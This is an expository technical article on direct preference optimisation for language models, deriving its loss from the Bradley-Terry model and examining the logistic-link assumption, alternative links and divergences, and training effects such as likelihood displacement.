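# Direct preference optimisation and its logistic link assumption

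## Preference pairs, rewards and the Bradley-Terry model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a more direct way to achieve a goal that others already pursued through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

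Both routes need a rule that connects how good two responses are with how often people pick the first over the second. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which calculates that frequency by applying the logistic function, an S-shaped curve, to the difference in quality. This assumes that people's choices follow that curve, which they may not. If they don't, DPO still produces a trained model, but it is not obvious what that model has learned.

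### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, units about the size of a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). For example, a three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01. Longer responses have tiny probabilities, so practitioners add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves.

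Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and π(y|x) is the probability of the response given the prompt. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives a probability distribution over actions for each situation, so a language model is a policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats the prompt as the situation and the complete response as a single action, with one reward at the end. The response doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so most of the reinforcement learning methods for handling long chains of decisions are unnecessary.

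Preference training starts from a model that can already answer questions. To build InstructGPT, the system ChatGPT was modelled on, OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by paid labellers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that this dataset had about 13,000 prompts. A frozen copy of the starting model usually serves as the *reference policy*, π_ref. Later training changes the policy π but not π_ref.

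### Collecting preference pairs

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people early on to grade responses on a scale, but found that people had trouble making consistent fine distinctions when they had to give an absolute number. Comparisons were easier, and almost as useful on synthetic tasks, so the team showed labellers four continuations of a text and asked for the best.

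The format has varied since. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The summaries came from the current policy, the initial policy, the post's human author and various baselines. The InstructGPT team had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses at a time, then split each ranking into all its pairs, giving 6 pairs from four responses and 36 from nine. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, so its pairs are always consistent, even if the same contractor might have judged them inconsistently one at a time.

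Whatever the format, the result is a set of *preference pairs*. Each is a triple (x, y_w, y_l) consisting of a prompt, the winning response and the losing one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions that some projects also let raters declare a tie, which the triple can't represent.

The rater can be a person or a language model. Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work in which a language model wrote the labels, guided only by a text rubric from humans. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses feedback from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, in one set of experiments. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) treats human labellers and closed models such as ChatGPT as equally good sources in principle, but uses a cheaper substitute, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that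 the researchers trained on about 700,000 pairs from public datasets. A machine's labels enter training in the same form as a person's, although the machine may not choose the way a person does.

Labels of either kind are noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Ziegler and colleagues, who had written the labelling instructions, agreed among themselves about 60% of the time on the harder task of picking the best of four, where guessing would give 25%. A label is therefore imperfect evidence that y_w is better than y_l, and a model of the labels has to give the probability of each one.

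### From rewards to choice probabilities

Suppose that every response has a *reward*, an unobserved number r(x,y) for how good it is as an answer to x, and that this number drives the labels. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supplies the missing step from rewards to labels. In its original form each competitor i has a positive strength p_i, and

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

A team of strength 3 beats a team of strength 1 three times in four. Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a network that can output any number, so it is common to write each strength as the exponential of a reward:

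P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))].

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(x,y₁)) leaves an expression in which the two rewards appear only through their difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u).

The function σ is the logistic function. Its values for small differences are worth having to hand.

| Reward difference | Probability that the better response wins | Odds | Log-odds |
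|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 7.4 to 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 20.1 to 1 | 3 |

Each extra unit of reward difference adds less to the probability column. The first unit adds 23 percentage points, the second 15 and the third 7, and no finite difference brings the probability to 1. Each extra unit multiplies the odds, p/(1−p), by e, about 2.7. The natural logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1−p)), is called the *log-odds*. The log-odds of a choice equal the reward difference, so the last column is identical to the first. This equality is the whole logistic assumption.

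Rewards under this model therefore have a fixed unit. If one response's reward is higher by 1, raters favour it at odds of about 2.7 to 1. The level of the rewards is arbitrary. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability, and the constant can differ between prompts because the labels only compare responses to the same prompt. The InstructGPT team used this freedom to shift its rewards so that the labellers' own demonstrations scored zero on average. DPO also depends on it, because it lets a term that could not be computed drop out of the derivation.

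A *link* is an increasing function that turns a reward difference into a choice probability, and the logistic function is one link among many. Any curve that climbs from 0 to 1 would do, provided that the probabilities of the two possible outcomes still sum to 1. (Statisticians mostly use the word for the inverse function, the one that leads from the probability back to the unbounded scale. Their "logit link" is the log-odds.)

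Nothing in the set-up so far requires the logistic function, and authors differ in how firmly they state the assumption. Rafailov and colleagues write that the Bradley-Terry model "stipulates" the form of the human preference distribution. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the logistic function as only approximating the preference probability, and Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF. The weaker wording seems safer, but DPO's algebra uses the formula as if it were exact.

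### Two-stage RLHF

Before DPO, the standard way to use preference pairs had two stages.

The first stage fits a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Engineers usually build it from the language model itself, swapping the layer that outputs token probabilities for one that outputs a single score. They then set its parameters, φ, by *maximum likelihood*: among all the settings the network could have, they look for the one that makes the observed labels most probable. In symbols, they minimise

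L(φ) = −E[log σ(r_φ(x,y_w) − r_φ(x,y_l))].

Here r_φ is the reward model and E is the average over the preference pairs in the dataset. The σ term is the probability of the label the rater gave, calculated from the reward model's scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. The logarithm turns the joint probability of the labels from a product into a sum, and the minus sign turns maximisation into minimisation.

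Suppose the reward model scores response A 2 points higher than response B. The loss is then −log 0.88, about 0.13, if the label favours A, and −log 0.12, about 2.13, if it favours B. Now suppose 100 raters compare A and B and 73 choose A. For this pair alone, the average loss is lowest when σ of the reward difference equals 0.73. The maximum likelihood estimate of the difference is therefore the log-odds of the raters' choices, log(73/27), or about 1.

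Real datasets rarely contain so many votes on one pair. Ziegler and colleagues sent only 5% of their queries to multiple labellers, five for each, to measure agreement. The network has to pool evidence across different prompts and responses, which is sensible only if the assumed formula holds across them.

In the second stage the reward model stays fixed and the policy changes. The aim is to maximise

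E[r_φ(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The average E is now over prompts from a dataset and responses that the policy π generates, so the first term is the policy's average score on its own responses. The second term is the *KL penalty*. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. The divergence is zero when π and π_ref are identical and positive otherwise. The positive number β sets how strongly this term penalises movement away from the reference policy, so a larger β allows less movement.

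In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. Changing the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4, and gives a divergence of 0.37. With β = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.04, which leaves a net gain of 0.36. With β = 1, the net gain is only 0.03, and a smaller change, to 0.73 and 0.27, raises it to 0.12.

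*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason for the KL penalty: the reward model is only an estimate of quality, and a policy that maximises it without restraint may exploit its errors. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* provides direct evidence of this. It trained policies against one reward model with different strengths of KL penalty, then had labellers compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Heavier optimisation made them worse even as their predicted scores kept rising, and eventually the scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. It also discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward response.

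### What DPO removed

The second stage was the computationally demanding one. A response consists of discrete tokens that the policy has to sample, so teams could not simply differentiate the objective and follow the gradient. They used reinforcement learning instead, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which the policy repeatedly generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy slightly. Besides the policy, the reference policy and the reward model, PPO needs a fourth network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. Liu and colleagues list the critic as one source of PPO's computation and memory demands. For the summarisation work, reinforcement learning on a model of 6.7 billion parameters took about 320 GPU-days.

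Rafailov and colleagues showed that neither the separate reward model nor the reinforcement learning loop is necessary. DPO trains the policy directly on the preference pairs with a single loss. This loss has the same logistic form as the reward model's, but uses the policy's own probabilities in place of the reward. Training does not require sampling from the policy. In the paper's experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO-based RLHF on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue.

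The DPO paper was well timed. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that when it appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most supposedly aligned open models had only gone through supervised fine-tuning. DPO still took some months to catch on. By Lambert's account, the breakthrough came that autumn with models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, after people found that DPO needed a lower learning rate. Reinforcement learning has since regained much of its popularity, above all for training on problems with checkable answers, and DPO is now one of several interchangeable optimisers in longer training recipes with many rounds.

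DPO removes the separate reward-modelling stage of RLHF but keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and its logistic link. Two-stage RLHF uses the link to fit a reward model, which engineers can test on new comparisons or replace before they train a policy against it. DPO puts the link in the loss that trains the policy, so engineers have no intermediate model to test or replace first.

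## How DPO turns a preference likelihood into a policy loss

DPO starts from the objective of RLHF's second stage, the expected reward minus the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues solved for the policy that maximises this objective, then rearranged the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy. They subtracted the rewards of two responses to the same prompt and put the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, which gave a loss with no separate reward in it.

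The same small example illustrates every step. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1. The reference policy therefore produces A, the worst response, most often.

### Solving for the best policy

The derivation assumes a *tabular policy*, an idealised policy that can give any probabilities to any responses, prompt by prompt. (Real networks cannot, which Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, treat as a source of error in its own right.) Under this assumption it is enough to solve the problem for a single prompt, so x can drop out of the notation for now. The objective is

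J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where both sums run over all possible responses. The reward r(y) is the same number as β log exp(r(y)/β), so the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / w(y)], where w(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

The weight w(y) is the reference probability scaled up or down according to the reward. If the weights summed to 1, the sum in J would be the KL divergence between π and w. They generally don't, so the next move is to divide them by their total, Z:

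Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), and π_opt(y) = w(y) / Z.

Now π_opt is a genuine probability distribution. Putting Z π_opt(y) in place of w(y), and using the fact that the probabilities π(y) sum to 1, gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_opt).

Z depends on the rewards, the reference policy and β, but not on π. The only way to raise J is to make the divergence smaller. It cannot fall below zero, and it equals zero only when π and π_opt are identical, a fact known as Gibbs' inequality. The proof takes one line. For every positive number t, log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Taking t = π_opt(y)/π(y) for each response that π can produce,

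−KL(π ‖ π_opt) = Σ π(y) log[π_opt(y) / π(y)] ≤ Σ [π_opt(y) − π(y)] ≤ 0.

The final inequality holds because the π(y) sum to 1 and the π_opt(y) sum to at most 1 over the same responses. Equality throughout requires π_opt(y) = π(y) for every response, so π_opt is the unique best policy.

In the example the calculation runs as follows.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Weight w | Best policy | Log-ratio of best policy to reference |
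|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |
| Total | 1 | | Z = 2.793 | 1 | |

We can check the result by using the formula for J to compare π_opt with other policies. For π_opt, J is log 2.793, or 1.027. The reference policy has no penalty, but its average reward is only 0.7, so J is 0.7. Always answering C gives a reward of 2 and a penalty of log(1/0.2) = 1.609, so J is 0.391. These two policies fall short of π_opt by 0.327 and 0.637, which are exactly their divergences from it.

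The best policy depends strongly on β. With β = 10, its probabilities are about 0.465, 0.308 and 0.227, which are close to the reference. With β = 0.1, it gives C a probability of more than 0.999.

Rafailov and colleagues credit this solution to earlier work, some of it from 2007. The solution was hard to use because Z is a sum over every response the model could give. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, and estimating Z takes a lot of computation even with a reward model already available.

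### Reading the reward off the policy

Taking logarithms of the formula for π_opt and rearranging, with the prompt back in the notation, gives

r(x,y) = β log[π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The term β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] is the *implied reward* of a policy π (papers call it the implicit reward). It is positive for responses that are more likely under π than under the reference policy, and negative for those that are less likely. In the example β = 1, so the implied rewards are the log-ratios −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. Adding log Z = 1.027 to each gives the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

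A negative implied reward doesn't mean that a response is worse than the reference policy's average. Response B has a true reward of 1, above the average of 0.7, yet its probability falls slightly, from 0.300 to 0.292, so its implied reward is negative. A response gains probability only if its true reward exceeds β log Z, which is 1.027 here. The sign of its implied reward therefore depends on the other responses the policy could give, and in this case C's high reward raises the threshold above B's reward.

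So far, the equation has given the best policy for a known reward. DPO uses it in reverse, to get an implied reward from a policy. Suppose that π is any policy that gives every response nonzero probability, and that its implied reward is the true reward. Each weight w(y) is then π_ref(y) × π(y)/π_ref(y), which is π(y). These weights sum to 1, so Z = 1 and π is the best policy for its own implied reward. The subtitle of the DPO paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this fact.

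### Subtracting two rewards

The equation for the reward still contains Z(x), which nobody can compute. But a preference label compares two responses to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both. Subtracting,

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β log[π_opt(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π_opt(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)].

In the example, the gaps equal the true reward gaps: 0.973 − (−0.027) = 1 between C and B, 1 between B and A, and 2 between C and A.

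The same result is simpler in terms of odds. The reference policy's odds of producing C rather than B are 0.2 to 0.3, or 0.67. The best policy's odds are 0.529 to 0.292, or 1.81, which is e times as large. In general, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between two responses by exp(reward difference/β), whatever other responses exist.

The subtraction removes Z(x) only when the feedback compares answers to the same prompt. If a label compared answers to two different prompts, β log Z(x) − β log Z(x′) would remain. If raters gave single responses a thumbs-up with probability σ(r(x,y)), Z(x) would also remain, because there would be no second reward to subtract.

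### The loss

The last step puts the reward difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns it into the probability of a label. Replacing the best policy with the policy in training, π_θ, where θ stands for the network's parameters, gives the *margin* of a preference pair, the implied reward of the winner minus that of the loser:

m_θ = β log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)].

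The model's probability for the observed label is σ(m_θ). Maximum likelihood then gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO(θ) = −E[log σ(m_θ)].

Lambert's four-line implementation of this loss needs only four log-probabilities for each pair, those of the two responses under the policy and under the reference policy. Suppose the winner's log-probability is −42 under the policy and −45 under the reference policy, and the loser's is −51 and −50. The log-ratios are then 3 and −1. With β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper's experiments, the margin is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, the probability of the label is 0.60 and the loss is 0.51. If training starts from the reference policy, every pair starts with a margin of zero and a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Gradient descent then lowers the loss by increasing the winners' log-ratios relative to the losers'.

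In the running example, suppose a large number of raters follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C. They choose B over A 73.1% of the time, C over B 73.1% of the time and C over A 88.1% of the time. An engineer who has only these votes and the reference policy, not the rewards, trains with DPO at β = 1. The average loss for each pair is lowest when σ(m_θ) equals the vote share, so the margins should be 1, 1 and 2, which can all hold at once. A margin of 1 between B and A means odds of (0.3/0.5) × e = 1.63 for B over A, and a margin of 1 between C and B means odds of (0.2/0.3) × e = 1.81 for C over B. These odds, and the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, fix the policy at 0.179 for A, 0.292 for B and 0.529 for C.

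This is the policy from the table. If the three pairs are equally common, training has reduced the average loss from 0.693 to 0.510. The remaining loss comes from the raters' randomness, so no policy can remove it.

A mild majority among raters can become near-certainty in the policy. If 73% of raters prefer one response, the margin between the two is about 1. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1 requires a gap of 10 between the two log-ratios, so the policy must multiply the reference policy's odds between the responses by e^10, or about 22,000. Two-stage RLHF with the same β has the same optimum, so this effect comes from the objective they share.

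### Which rewards a policy can represent

DPO optimises over only the rewards implied by a policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, at least for a tabular policy, this does not rule out any reward function that a separate reward model could have learned.

In the DPO paper, two reward functions are *equivalent* if their difference depends only on the prompt: r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x) for some function f. For three responses to the same prompt, the rewards 0, 1, 2 are not equivalent to 0, 2, 4, because the gaps between them differ. This relation divides all reward functions into classes, and two lemmas show why the differences within a class don't matter.

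By Lemma 1, adding f(x) to every reward changes no choice probability, as already noted for the Bradley-Terry model. By Lemma 2, equivalent rewards have the same best policy under the KL penalty, because adding f(x) multiplies both the weight w(y) of every response and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), so their ratio is unchanged. We therefore cannot tell from the labels or the resulting policy which reward in a class is the "real" one, and RLHF does not depend on which it is.

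Theorem 1 assumes that β > 0 and that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. Every class then contains a reward of the form β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] for some policy π. The proof subtracts β log Z(x) from any reward r in the class. This term depends only on the prompt, so the new reward is still in the class. By the inversion formula, the new reward is the implied reward of r's best policy.

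Each class contains only one such reward. If two policies π and π′ had equivalent implied rewards, then π′(y|x) would equal π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β) for every response. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so exp(f(x)/β) = 1 and the policies are the same. In the example, this reward takes the values −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. Requiring probabilities to sum to 1 fixes the arbitrary constant in the rewards at the value that makes Z equal to 1, so the code never has to compute the sum over 10^470 responses.

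DPO is equivalent to two-stage RLHF because the reward model's loss is the same for every reward in a class, and each class corresponds to exactly one policy that gives every response some probability. Searching over these policies with the DPO loss is therefore the same as searching over classes of rewards with the reward model's loss. If a fitted reward minimises the reward model's loss, the best policy for that reward minimises the DPO loss.

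Rafailov and colleagues sum this up by writing that they "do not lose any generality in our reward model". The claim is correct, but it means only that, for any reward function, some policy represents its equivalence class.

The network in use may not be able to express that policy. Theorem 1 requires some policy to exist, but training can only reach policies that the network's parameters allow.

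The theorem assumes that a reward function exists and finds a policy for it. If most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function gives those majorities, and the theorem can't be used to predict the policy that DPO will produce. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the logistic function is the right way to turn reward differences into choices, since it only requires a choice model that predicts the same choices for equivalent rewards.

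The labels may also fail to single out one policy. A dataset usually contains two responses to a prompt, and the loss for that pair constrains only the difference between their log-ratios. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) change the original objective so that the penalty counts only the responses that appear in the dataset for a given prompt. They prove that the same four steps then produce the same DPO loss, although the two objectives can have very different optimal policies. The derivation shows that the loss follows from the RLHF objective, but not that this is the only objective behind the loss, or that a policy with a low loss is close to the reference policy on responses outside the data.

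### What the KL penalty contributes

The log-ratio in the margin comes from the KL penalty, not from how people choose. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) shows this by replacing the penalty with other *f-divergences*. An f-divergence is the average, over the reference policy's responses, of some function f of the ratio π/π_ref, and f(u) = u log u gives the KL penalty.

The reward formula for this family has a short explanation. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another must bring no gain. The net benefit of extra probability on a response y is r(y) − β f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where f′ is the derivative of f, so this quantity must be equal for all responses. Calling the common value λ,

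r(y) = β f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ.

Since λ is the same for every response to a prompt, it cancels from reward differences, just as β log Z did. For the KL penalty, f′(u) = log u + 1, which gives the log-ratio again. For the forward KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the two policies, f′(u) = −1/u, and the implied reward is −β π_ref/π.

The argument fails if the best policy gives some response zero probability, because there is then no probability left to take away from that response and the net benefits need not be equal. The chi-squared divergence, with f(u) = (u − 1)², has this problem. In the running example with β = 0.25, the best policy under this divergence gives A, B and C probabilities of 0, 0.36 and 0.64. The formula β f′(π/π_ref) then gives them values of −0.5, 0.1 and 1.1. The gap between C and B is 1, as it should be, but the gap between B and A is 0.6 instead of 1.

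Wang and colleagues proved that the substitution works if f′ is invertible and undefined at zero, which admits the forward KL and Jensen-Shannon divergences and excludes chi-squared and total variation. Pipano and colleagues later found that, for smooth functions whose slope has a limit at zero, the exact condition is that f′(u) falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero. Reducing a response's probability all the way to zero then always adds more to the divergence penalty than to the expected reward. They also found that f need not be convex, although all earlier work had required it.

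*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) points out that a different divergence leads to a different policy even if the rewards are the same. These variants all still pass the reward difference through the logistic function, so they keep the same model of the raters and change only how the policy depends on the rewards.

### Where the logistic function enters

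Z cancels because choices depend on the difference between two rewards, whatever function turns that difference into a probability. In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start from axioms about choice that are weaker than the Bradley-Terry model. They derive choice probabilities of the form F(u(x,y) − u(x,y′)), where u serves as the reward and F can be any strictly increasing function that meets a mild condition on its values. They then check that Z still cancels. Their version also allows raters to decline to choose, in which case F(z) and F(−z) can sum to less than 1.

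Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, reaches the same form from econometrics, where models with an unknown link have a long history. He assumes that people choose y₁ over y₀ with probability Φ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₀)) and leaves Φ unknown. When he writes the rewards in terms of the policy, the prompt-dependent term cancels and β is absorbed into Φ, because rescaling the input of an unknown function gives another unknown function. DPO is the special case that assumes Φ is logistic.

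Votes alone don't determine both the steepness of the link and the size of the rewards. If people chose according to σ(2 × reward difference), DPO would infer rewards twice as large as the true ones, and the resulting policy would be optimal for the true rewards at half the intended β.

The logistic function is therefore needed only when the margin becomes a probability. For any link Φ, with Φ(−u) = 1 − Φ(u) so that the two outcomes sum to 1, the same derivation gives

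L_Φ(θ) = −E[log Φ(m_θ)].

Setting Φ = σ gives DPO. For a pair on which a share p of raters choose y₁, the average loss is lowest when Φ(m) = p, where m is the implied reward of y₁ minus that of y₂. If the policy can fit every pair, it therefore satisfies

β log[π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] = Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the link. For a vote share of 73.1% the logistic link gives a margin of 1. The *probit* link, which uses the cumulative normal curve instead, gives 0.62. The votes, the reference policy and β are the same in both cases, so the assumed link alone decides how much the policy moves.

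Zhou and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion, that designers of preference losses can forget about the choice model altogether. Their main theorem concerns *proper* losses, those that are lowest on average when the predicted probability is the true one. For any strictly increasing loss curve and any strictly increasing link, they show that some proper loss connects the two. This seems too weak to support the conclusion if the aim is to recover the rewards. The proper loss in the theorem may need different curves for the two possible outcomes of a comparison, whereas DPO applies one curve to every pair, whichever response won. The average DPO loss on a pair with vote share p is

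p log(1 + e^−m) + (1 − p) log(1 + e^m),

and its minimum is at m = log(p/(1 − p)), whatever link produced the votes. Reinterpreting the loss does not move that minimum.

The derivation also works for rankings of more than two responses. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the rater picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The probability of each pick is exp(reward) divided by the sum of exp(reward) over the responses still available. If responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the ranking C, B, A has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. Rafailov and colleagues substitute the implied rewards into this model, and Z cancels because Z(x)^β multiplies the top and bottom of every fraction. This extension uses more of the data in a ranking, but it keeps the logistic assumption for pairs because the model reduces to Bradley-Terry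 when there are only two responses.

A loss can also use the same margin without being derived from a link. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) replaces −log σ with a general convex function, which gives a family of losses that includes DPO and several alternatives. One member is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which penalises the squared distance between the log-ratio gap and a fixed target, 1/(2β), so its loss rises once the gap exceeds the target. No increasing link Φ can produce this loss, because −log Φ never rises as the margin grows.

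## What the DPO loss does during training

The derivation describes the policy at the minimum of the loss. Training usually stops well before that minimum, so the trained policy also depends on how each update changes the probabilities of the two responses in a pair and of all other responses.

### One update

Take the pair from the previous section, whose four log-probabilities give a margin of 0.4 at β = 0.1. The slope of −log σ(m) is −σ(−m), and the two reference log-probabilities are constants, so the gradient of the loss for one pair is

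∇L = −β σ(−m) [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)].

Gradient descent moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the gradient, towards a higher log-probability for the winner and a lower one for the loser. The bracket gives the direction of the update, which is scaled by the factor in front, here 0.1 × 0.401, or 0.040. If both responses open with the same words, the gradients of those tokens cancel in the bracket, so only the tokens that follow contribute to the update.

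Rafailov and colleagues averaged this gradient over 64 pairs at a time and gradually raised the learning rate to one millionth over the first 150 steps. The reference policy never changes, so engineers can calculate its log-probabilities once and store them. Lambert estimates that this saves about half of peak memory.

The weight σ(−m) is the probability that the policy, read as a Bradley-Terry model, gives to the label the rater did not choose. It shrinks as the margin m grows.

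| Margin | Loss | Weight | Log-ratio gap at β = 0.1 | Log-ratio gap at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 | −20 | −4 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 20 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 40 | 8 |

A pair with a margin of 4 has about one twenty-eighth of the weight it had at the start of training. Rafailov and colleagues report that, in practice, naively removing this weight could make the language model degenerate.

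The weight also explains why the margin settles at a value that matches the raters' vote share. Suppose 73 of 100 raters prefer y₁. At a margin of 1, their labels push the margin up with a total weight of 73 × 0.269, or 19.6, and the other 27 push it down with 27 × 0.731, or 19.7. These nearly balance, so the margin stays near 1. If all the labels agree, none push the margin back down, and it can keep growing for as long as training lasts.

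This balance depends on the link. For a general link Φ, the weight at margin m is Φ′(m)/Φ(m), which simplifies to σ(−m) only in the logistic case. The logistic weight never exceeds 1, however badly the policy misranks a pair, whereas the probit weight grows without bound as the margin falls, from 0.055 at a margin of 2 to 0.80 at zero and 2.37 at −2. The choice of link therefore affects which pairs dominate an update, as well as where training ends.

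β appears twice in the gradient. As a multiplier it makes the first update five times larger at β = 0.5 than at β = 0.1, although optimisers such as RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used, divide by the recent size of the gradient and so cancel most of this difference. β also converts log-ratios into margins, and this effect remains. To bring the weight down to 0.119, the gap between the log-ratios has to reach 20 at β = 0.1 but only 4 at β = 0.5. A small β therefore keeps the pressure on for longer.

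### Both responses can become less likely

The loss depends on the two log-ratios only through their difference. Continue with the same pair, and compare two policies that training might produce.

| | Winner's log-probability | Loser's log-probability | Log-ratios | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −45 | −50 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Policy 1 | −42 | −51 | 3 and −1 | 0.4 | 0.513 |
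| Policy 2 | −48 | −60 | −3 and −10 | 0.7 | 0.403 |

Policy 2 has the lower loss even though it makes the winner about 20 times less likely than the reference policy does, because it reduces the loser's probability by an even larger factor. The probability removed from these two responses has to go to other responses, about which this pair provides no information.

A fall of this kind can be correct. In the example with responses A, B and C, the best policy slightly lowers B's probability because C is better. The fall is a problem when the probability moves to worse responses instead.

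In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the loss also falls. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Earlier papers had attributed it to limited model capacity, long responses, large numbers of training examples or the initial fine-tuning. To rule these out, the team used a minimal task in which the model had to say, in a single token, whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. After ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this ten times with different prompts.

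| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of preferred token, before and at its lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 |

The largest drop in probability, for Llama-3-8B, was mostly harmless because the tokens that gained most were other spellings of the same answer, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. The results were worse when the two tokens had similar meanings. For example, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" raised the probability of "Yes".

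The cause is that responses share the network's parameters. A language model calculates a hidden vector from the text so far and scores each token by the inner product of that vector with the token's own output vector. An update shifts the hidden vector in the direction of the winner's output vector minus the loser's, which changes the score of every token in the vocabulary. If each response had its own adjustable score, an update on one pair would raise the winner's score, lower the loser's and leave the rest unchanged, so the winner would always gain probability.

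A one-dimensional example reproduces the effect. Let the output vectors be the numbers 1 for Yes, −1 for No and −2 for Never, with starting probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Training the model to prefer No to Never moves the hidden number in the direction −1 − (−2) = 1. If the hidden number rises by 1 and the output vectors stay fixed, the scores change by 1, −1 and −2. The new probabilities are 0.69 for Yes, 0.28 for No and 0.03 for Never. With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313, as it would if No had gained probability, but the model now usually answers Yes.

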